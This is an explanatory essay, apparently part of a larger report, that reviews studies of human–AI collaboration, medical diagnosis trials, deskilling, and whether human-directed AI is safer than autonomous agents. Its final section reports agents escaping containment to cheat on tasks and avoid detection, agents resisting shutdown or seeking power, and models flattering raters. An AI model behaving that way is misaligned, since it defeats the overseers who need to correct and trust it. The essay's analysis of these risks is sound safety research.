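Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, people can't learn which of their corrections were mistakes, so they have no way to lower h. Pairs did somewhat better where they got feedback, though the difference is tentative.

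The studies in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This gap has not closed since the 2024 analysis, and it has not clearly widened, because the margins of error overlap.

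Pairs of a person and an AI did better when they divided the labour. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the rest in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also left out work that had not been peer reviewed, so many of the studies tested models that are now well behind current ones.

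### Conversation changes the AI's answer

The formula treats the AI's answer as fixed before the person sees it. That fits a radiologist reading a score, but a practitioner using a language model can dispute its answer, correct its assumptions and ask again.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to above the model's own score. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39 per cent by itself but still raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

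Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which people received advice and an explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so conversation may not explain the whole contrast. Still, this contrast is the best evidence that conversation can produce something neither side had at the start.

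People also differed in how much they gained, and those who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who gained most were good at inferring what the AI knew. Their advantage may not last, because GPT-4o got 29 per cent of the questions wrong and a current model would leave far fewer for a person to correct.

Conversation can also lower the AI's accuracy. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the reasoning came from an expert, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they copied it from the expert's list. When the reasoning had missed the diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost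 zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The AI's accuracy depends partly on the person directing it. In a human-directed partnership, the practitioner has most of her influence before the AI starts, through her instructions and the knowledge she supplies. Good input can raise the AI's accuracy even if she never corrects an answer, and bad input can lower it, though newer models seem less affected by bad input.

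### Trials of medical diagnosis

Medicine has the most careful comparisons of experts with and without a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors each worked through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. Doctors with the usual references scored 74 per cent and doctors who also had GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

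The doctors in the earlier trial had received no training in using the model, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the AI-only runs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore changed how 70 doctors worked with GPT-4 on the same cases. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent if they assessed the case before seeing the AI's view, and 85 per cent if they saw the AI's view first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from either AI-assisted score. The better workflow seems to have recovered most of what doctors lost in the earlier trial, but they still did not outperform the AI alone.

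Seeing the AI's view first also led to better final diagnoses and next steps. The opposite order suits a choice between two defensible options, because asking for the expert's view first helps keep it independent. But when a question has a correct answer that the AI usually gives, that independence can reduce accuracy.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on difficult written cases about kidney disease. The 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2 per cent of cases for participants without AI, 57.5 per cent for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

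Bentegeac and colleagues report that AI-induced errors were rare, with only one of 69 initially correct answers becoming wrong after a wrong suggestion. That measures harm compared with the doctor alone, while h measures it compared with the AI alone, and by that measure the doctors did a lot of harm. Their final accuracy of 57.5 per cent was about three-quarters of GPT-5's 77.1 per cent, so they must have ended up wrong on at least a quarter of the cases GPT-5 got right, even if they never fixed one of its mistakes. With h at 0.25 and a at 0.771, they would have needed to fix about 84 per cent of its mistakes to match GPT-5 alone. Mostly they spoiled a right answer by keeping a wrong one of their own. In the 178 cases where the doctor started out wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to a correct answer in 85.

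A written case is tidier than a consultation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. In some of them, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not. The difference may be due to chance, but even the doctors who could not see the suggestion often made the same mistake as the AI. If a doctor would often make that mistake unprompted, she is less likely to notice it when the AI does.

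*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. An AI assistant built into the medical record checked what the officers wrote and raised alerts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the assistant but was still compatible with no effect.

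| Trial | Cases | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Written, from real patients | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | The same written cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Written | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Spoken, simulated patients | 62.3% | 74.6% | No such group |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real patients | 2.0% treatment failure | 2.2% treatment failure | No such group |

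(The trials scored different things, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.)

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the Kenyan officers' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the officers had the assistant. But 98 per cent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for better decisions to improve that result. The officers also often did not follow good advice. In 1,000 visits with the most serious kind of alert, the experts judged about 92 per cent of the assistant's advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of those visits, and the experts considered the officer's response justified in only 28 per cent. The officers had met the patients and may have known things that were not in the record, though probably not often enough to explain such a large gap.

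AI now seems to help doctors with open-ended diagnosis, but in all three trials that also tested the AI alone, it scored at least as well as the doctors it was helping. Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The claim about diagnosis relies only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the later trials contradict it.

None of those three comparisons used live patients, which favours the AI. As Goh and colleagues point out, clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and summarised them, so the AI's 92 per cent partly reflects the clinicians' work.

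### Correcting answers and setting aims

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If the AI's mistakes are worse than the reviewer's, her review may be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. With c = 0.4, h = 0.1 and an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, she fixes two mistakes per 100 answers and introduces 9.5. Her review does more good than harm if the mistakes she fixes do, on average, more than 4.75 times as much damage as those she introduces.

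AI mistakes can be very large. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 to write 20 programs for a statistics competition. Three did not run, and two others produced estimates that were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Newer models probably fail like this less often. Such failures are easy to spot, so a reviewer who intervenes only to stop absurd results would have an h close to zero and would pass the test at almost any level of accuracy.

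Scoring single answers also leaves out how work unfolds over time. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose measurements are identical at one moment, though one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A system that classifies each moment separately gives both the same prediction, but the doctor has to manage the course of each patient's illness.

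The biggest omission is decisions with no agreed right answer, and it matters most for human-directed partnerships. An experiment can calculate *a* only if somebody has already decided what counts as a right answer. When an 84-year-old man has failing kidneys, everyone may agree on the diagnosis but not know whether he should start dialysis, which could give him more time but would take up much of his week. That depends on what he wants, which no answer key contains. Trials of treatment decisions come a little closer. In one that *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors on written management cases by 6.5 points, but the researchers still graded the decisions against a fixed scoring guide.

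In this invented example, a practitioner improves results by choosing the aim but worsens them by checking the answers. Suppose an AI working alone identifies its client's real aim 80 per cent of the time and then gets the answer right 95 per cent of the time. If a right answer to the wrong question is worthless, the AI succeeds in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of cases. A practitioner who picks the right aim 95 per cent of the time and leaves the answers alone raises the success rate to about 90 per cent. If she also reviews every answer, with the same c and h as before, the rate falls to 83 per cent.

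This argument holds only if the practitioner is better than the AI at choosing aims, which the diagnosis trials did not test. The man with failing kidneys has the right to set his own aims, since it is his life. His doctor has to find out what he wants, and an AI could ask him too. She may do this better because she has known him for years or because he tells her things he wouldn't type, but that is a claim about skill and could be false. She also adds nothing if she takes the aim from the AI, as most of the analysts in the Greenfields trial did when choosing measures. To test whether doctors are better at finding out what patients want, researchers could have doctors and an AI each interview the same patients and recommend a treatment, then ask the patients which recommendation came closer to what they wanted.

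## Does directing an AI wear away the skill that directing needs?

A practitioner can set sensible aims for an AI and notice its mistakes largely because she has done the work herself. If the AI now does most of that work, she may gradually lose the skill she needs to direct it, and people who start after her may never acquire it. There is good evidence that people learn less when an AI does a task for them, but much weaker evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have.

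### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, mostly routine ones, and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But the routine work kept her skills up. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because a process that needs a person is usually behaving oddly.

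Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build it by acting and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Suppose the surveyor looks at 200 damp walls a year, ten of which are odd. If an AI handles the ordinary walls, she sees only the ten odd ones, and no longer sees the kind she learned from to recognize an ordinary wall. If the AI improves until just two walls a year need her, she gets even less practice, on harder cases.

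In the earlier example, her review was worth having only if the AI was less than 80 per cent accurate. If lack of practice halves the share of the AI's mistakes that she fixes, that threshold drops to about 67 per cent.

A practitioner who directs an AI does more than Bainbridge's operators, who mostly watched, so the practitioner's skills should fade more slowly. Bainbridge noted that operators who face frequent alarms still get plenty of experience controlling the process.

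### Does overseeing an AI weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies. Some of these found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, tending to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests and that an agent will do what its plan says. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

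Most of this evidence shows people making less effort while the AI is helping, and they might do as well as ever if they tried harder. The idea that overseeing agents wears away a lasting ability is an inference. To test it, researchers would have to follow people for months as they oversee agents and measure what they can still do unaided.

Mitchell and colleagues also infer that weak oversight could make the AI worse. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, and a tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training rewards plans that read well, such as confident summaries that leave out complications. Such plans are easier to approve without thinking, so the next overseer checks even less.

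They call this a "potential" feedback loop and do not measure it. Parts of it have support, since people do prefer models that agree with them. They suggest looking for it by checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. The loop would be weaker if developers relied on automated tests or another AI's ratings instead of users' approvals, but users would then have less influence on how models behave.

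### Endoscopists after a period with AI

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The drop is serious, but the study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of it.

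The study does not show a lasting loss either, because the doctors were still using the software in other procedures. They may have got used to waiting for the marks, a habit that could disappear within weeks.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how endoscopists perform once the AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

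| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. That is plausible, but their trial could easily have missed a loss of skill. The software did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The margin of error is also consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience over the same period, which could have hidden a decline.

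So experts may do worse without AI while they are in the habit of using it, but neither study shows that they stay worse.

### Learning to program with an AI

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. A surveyor who has stopped reading meters can probably recover the skill with some practice, but a trainee who has never read one would be learning it for the first time.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave half of 52 programmers an assistant running GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used, and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not clearly faster. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and those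 without it probably learned by working out what had gone wrong.

The programmers with AI used it in very different ways:

| What they asked the AI for | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Help at first, then all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated debugging and checking | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Explanations of concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
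| Code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Code first, then questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people in the first and last rows all had the AI write their code. Those in the last row then asked questions until they understood it, which took them four or five minutes longer. This is only a hint, because that row has just two people and everyone was free to choose how to work, but following it takes only a few extra minutes.

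Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared the two by having 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and with more accurate code, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then extended their game without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, and they did worse after adjusting for their better starting code.

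Novices using the agent also submitted code as accurate as the experts', though they understood it less. So an employer who sees only the finished work can't tell which juniors are learning.

Both experiments tested people on the same day, so they measure what people failed to learn or understand, not the loss of an established skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring effort. In one of its trials, people solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, this group got 71 per cent right and the others 77 per cent. Adults don't forget fractions that quickly, so the gap probably reflects missed practice and less effort. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, which made it easier not to try.

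It is unclear how far such results apply to years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data from deployed AI systems cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

### Where will future directors come from?

A person can sometimes direct work she could never have done herself. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain whom one of them met while consulting. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in Power BI, a program she had never used. She pasted in code from ChatGPT, and at first nothing worked. She did better once she asked for the steps to take instead of a finished product, and checked the results against her Excel reports and the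 accounting system. She caught the mistake when the code returned figures for a whole year instead of the days she wanted.

Maya still can't program in the usual sense. She could direct the work because fifteen years of restaurant accounting had given her another way to check it. A trainee who starts with an agent today has neither programming skill nor that experience. Maya's is also a single successful case, so it shows that such supervision is possible but not how often it works.

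Rousse and Scapini cite research showing that junior hiring has slowed in work exposed to AI, though economists dispute the cause. Routine work used to train a junior while earning money for the firm. If an AI does that work more cheaply, her training becomes a separate cost, and a rival can hire her once she is useful. Each firm then has a reason to leave training to the others, even if all of them will need experienced people in ten years.

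Rousse and Scapini propose what they call AI-calibrated apprenticeship. A novice accountant would do only some reconciliations by hand. She would then compare an AI's reconciliations with known examples and work out why some were wrong, with a mentor to explain what she missed. She could see far more cases this way than a traditional apprentice. The proposal fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who met more errors learned more, but Rousse and Scapini call it exploratory and have not tested it.

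### Which skills still matter?

Some of the skills that AI replaces are no great loss. Maya managed without programming syntax, and the accountant who noticed the missing packaging firm did not need to match invoices by eye. But she did need to know her suppliers, and she probably learned about them by matching invoices. Practicing an obsolete skill can still be how people learn one they need. A firm that drops the obsolete skill has to find another way to teach the needed one, which is hard if nobody has ever written it down.

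Directing is also a skill, and people get better at it. Maya learned what to ask for, and Candelon and colleagues' cyborgs learned to work with AI, though their self-automators did not. Practice at directing probably helps most when the person has to make choices and soon sees the results. Maya could compare her dashboard with the accounts the same day, while the surveyor waits six months to learn whether a wall has dried.

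Directing an AI also doesn't fully replace the older skill. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who started out knowing more about web programming understood their code better, even when an agent had written it.

### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. Neither paper tests this remedy, though the reasoning is strong and airline pilots already practise rare emergencies in simulators. The Polish study suggests that some unaided work may not be enough. Its 19 doctors performed about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell. They would not normally have found out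 straight away which growths they had missed, so unaided practice may need feedback to work.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it without. They offer this as one remedy for fatigue and have not tested whether it preserves skill.

Deliberate friction, which makes people do some of the thinking before the AI helps, has the best support. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor prevented part of the harm. In Liu and colleagues' own trial, people who mainly asked for hints later got 76 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who mainly asked for answers, although participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving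 people feedback on their own thinking reduces how much of it they hand to an AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less.

All this evidence concerns learning or effort over short periods, so it supports friction for trainees more than for experts. People also tend to dislike friction. The students studied by Balepur and colleagues preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less, so companies have little reason to sell a tool that makes its users work harder.

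Tests without AI could at least show who has the skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online practice records to the entry lists of contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. The data are observational, so they can't confirm this explanation. Still, a firm that occasionally tested its juniors without AI would learn who has the skill, which it can't judge from their finished work, and the juniors would have a reason to practise.

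A reliable AI makes spending on training hard to justify. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. An employer who bases the training budget on how often people have to step in will cut it as the AI improves. It would make more sense to base the budget on how much damage a person could do, or fail to prevent, when she has to take over.

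## Is an AI that a person directs safer than one that acts alone?

An AI that a person directs is probably safer than one that acts alone, mainly because people limit its tasks and tools and check its work. Some advocates make a bolder argument, in which the safety comes from the AI having no goals of its own:

1. The worst dangers come from AI systems that pursue their own goals over long periods.
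2. An AI can be highly capable without having such goals.
3. A person can supply the goals instead.
4. So people can use the AI's abilities without the worst dangers.

If this is right, people could benefit from very capable AI before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend.

### Why goals are dangerous

Even a goal that sounds harmless can be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running and controls more resources, so it may resist being switched off or seek power. Developers also struggle to give an agent the goal they intend. They may state it in a way that allows another reading, or the agent may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training.

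For example, if a firm rewards an agent for leaving few invoices unmatched, the agent could learn to match them loosely. If it ran for years and could edit its own instructions, it would score better by stopping the accountant from tightening her matching rules.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals and what actions it can take. Developers can reduce the danger by narrowing an AI's knowledge, limiting its actions or shortening the period over which it plans. An accountant who hands over one reconciliation at a time, with read-only access to the books, shortens the AI's planning period and limits its actions without changing the model.

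The danger can also arise in short tasks. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Somebody had assigned those tasks, so an agent is not safe just because a person told it what to do.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue against full autonomy on grounds that depend much less on AI having goals of its own. They reviewed products and research against 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. An early mistake can carry through all the later steps. An outsider can hijack an agent that has access to confidential files, and actions that are safe one at a time can do harm in combination. Some benefits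 grow too, including efficiency and the range of help an agent can offer. They therefore oppose only full autonomy, and favour agents that people keep some control over.

In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 2026 incident in which a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's harmful change to a software project. These cases show that a person can catch a machine's mistake, but not how often people do. The people in 1980 also had a second source of information to check against.

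It is also unclear which agents the paper rules out. At the lowest level of its scale, a model has no effect on what a program does next. At successive levels, it chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". The accountant's agent wrote and ran a script, but she had set the rules and could reject the result, so whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on what counts as a constraint.

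### Tools that only advise

The idea of a capable AI without goals is older than today's language models. In 2012 Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. As he describes them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating from their data which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives. A programmer who can separate the two steps can leave out the one that carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason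 to expect such a tool to deceive anyone, because it has no stake in what the user does next.

He also answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data, saying that it could work from fixed data and recommend what to collect. Others told him that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that people that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

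Gwern's much-cited 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose out to agents. Agents have a commercial advantage because people would rather be driven somewhere than given directions, and because a person who must approve every action slows the system down. Agents should also be better at thinking. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Similarly, a model can learn more from less data if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

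Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. It also covers only capability, so an agent that could behave like a tool might still be more dangerous than a tool.

An AI that only gives advice still affects the world. So many drivers follow Google Maps that its suggestions change the traffic it is predicting. A tool's summary may leave out the one drawback its user would have cared about, and people check less as they come to trust the tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool looks for the best use of its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If a housing association asked such a tool for the cheapest way to survey 10,000 damp houses, a sensible plan might be to let the AI run the whole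 programme.

Some researchers reply that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, so the part that makes it an agent can be a small addition. That makes a capable tool possible, but also makes it easy to turn the tool into an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training for effectiveness tends to produce agents anyway, and that AI companies want agents because customers do. Events have clearly favoured Gwern's view of what companies would build. Karnofsky's case that tools are safer holds up better.

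A human-directed partnership gets only part of the protection he described, because its AI carries out actions. It gets more when the practitioner reserves the consequential steps for people. The surveyor's agent writes a report by itself, but someone else decides whether to dig up the flower bed. Under the accountant's rule to "write nothing off", her agent did the matching but could only advise on the debts.

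### Cyborgism

In 2023, two alignment researchers who write as NicholasKees and janus proposed another way to get ability without goals, which they called cyborgism. It uses base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. They regard a base model as a simulator. Given the start of a quarrel, it writes both sides without steering towards a win for either. They compare this to a ball rolling over uneven ground. The ball obeys physics, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up.

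Base models therefore drift off the subject and make obvious mistakes. Companies correct this with further training, which turns the model into an assistant. NicholasKees and janus argued that each correction also gives the model something a dangerous agent would need, and that the training narrows what the model can write. They preferred to leave the model without this training and have a person direct it.

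Loom, built by janus, is the main example of a tool for this. The person writes an opening, the model produces several continuations, and Loom displays them as branches of a tree. She picks a branch, perhaps edits a sentence, and has the model continue from there. She can also cut off branches that have drifted off topic or return to an earlier fork. A researcher wondering why an AI might hide its abilities during a test could generate eight continuations of her first paragraph, discard six that repeat familiar points, and follow the other two separately. She and the AI take turns, as the consultants called cyborgs did with theirs, but a paragraph at a time.

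The method grew out of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game through which janus began spending hours a day with GPT-3 in 2020. While playing, janus noticed that the model's first attempt was usually far worse than its best. An early home-made interface showed up to a dozen continuations at once. With it, janus could steer a story almost anywhere without writing a word, but could control only a limited number of its features at a time.

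Some arithmetic shows why both are true. Choosing one of eight continuations conveys at most three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. Twenty such choices select one path out of 8²⁰, or about a billion billion. But if each continuation is 100 words long, the finished text has 2,000 words and contains about 10,000 bits, using Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter. Her choices supplied at most 60 of those bits. The rest came from the model and chance, apart from anything she typed. Her choices may still determine everything she cares about, but only if she knew what to look for.

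NicholasKees and janus wanted to train alignment researchers to work this way, and to get as much useful thinking as possible from language models before anyone built a dangerous agent. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal. janus said that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, and that the greater benefit was getting a feel for how such models behave.

Besides the objection that the person would be the slowest part of the system, they worried most that the same tools would speed up research on making AI more powerful. Alignment research is more verbal and philosophical, while capabilities research relies more on trial and error, so they thought it might be possible to build tools that mainly help alignment. By default, though, they expected anything they built to be useful for both. An interface that helps one researcher think through an argument would help almost anybody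 whose work involves arguments. They therefore suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-made tools, and were prepared to abandon the project if the risk grew too great. But they admitted that these precautions would probably work less well as the tools became more useful.

Another risk is that someone automates the person's role, which could turn a safe partnership into an agent that acts alone. NicholasKees and janus foresaw a strong temptation to record the person's choices and train a model to make them. A saved Loom tree suits this well because it records which continuation the person preferred at every fork, and developers use the same kind of data to train models on human preferences.

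### Who is steering?

NicholasKees and janus wrote that in a cyborg, a person working with a language model, only the person steers. Critics soon objected that the model steers too, because each continuation it writes already goes in a direction the person did not choose. The model learned from text by people with their own aims, and it can write characters who make plans. One critic asked how anyone would tell whether the person was still in control.

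The best reply is that a base model doesn't consistently steer the text in one direction. Its continuations vary, and the practitioner can discard the ones she dislikes.

This reply depends on the continuations differing. In the Greenfields trial, an agent without instructions to take sides made the same five analytical choices in 91 per cent of runs. If an analyst asked it for eight independent drafts, all eight would contain those choices about 47 per cent of the time (0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47). She would then have no alternatives to choose from on those questions, and could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. A practitioner who asks for alternatives should therefore specify which decision they must differ on.

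Neither the Greenfields agent nor today's leading models are base models. Bengio describes how developers now add several kinds of trial-and-error training after a model has learned to predict text. They reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers, completing tasks with tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Afterwards, the model behaves as if it were still pursuing whatever the training rewarded, which can include things nobody meant to reward, such as flattering the raters.

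So most models a practitioner would want to direct no longer only simulate, which was the claim that made cyborgism look safe. She can still use Loom's method with one of them and will find ideas she would have missed. But if the model consistently favours some outcome, that preference is likely to appear in every branch. Some developers still publish base models, but using one means giving up much of what makes current agents useful.

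### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues respond in a 2025 paper by proposing a different kind of model, a "Scientist AI", which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely something is. Unlike a base model, it would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. It would help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research on building more capable AI safely.

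*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a politician says a bridge is safe, the data record only that the politician said so. The model must explain why the politician said it, and one possible explanation is that the bridge is safe. Second, the training never rewards the model for what happens after it answers. The model can predict that forecasting a bank run would cause one, but it gets no reward for causing it.

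They then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model by accident:

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous models among possible models with about the same training score, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small but does not measure them for a real system.

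The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that all served the same plan. If a plan needed 20 false assurances of safety, and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of getting all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But a hidden goal could produce them together, so the argument depends heavily on training not favouring such a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training rewards such a goal, and that sustained false answers would worsen the model's score. They concede that a model might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which its explanations would not reveal.

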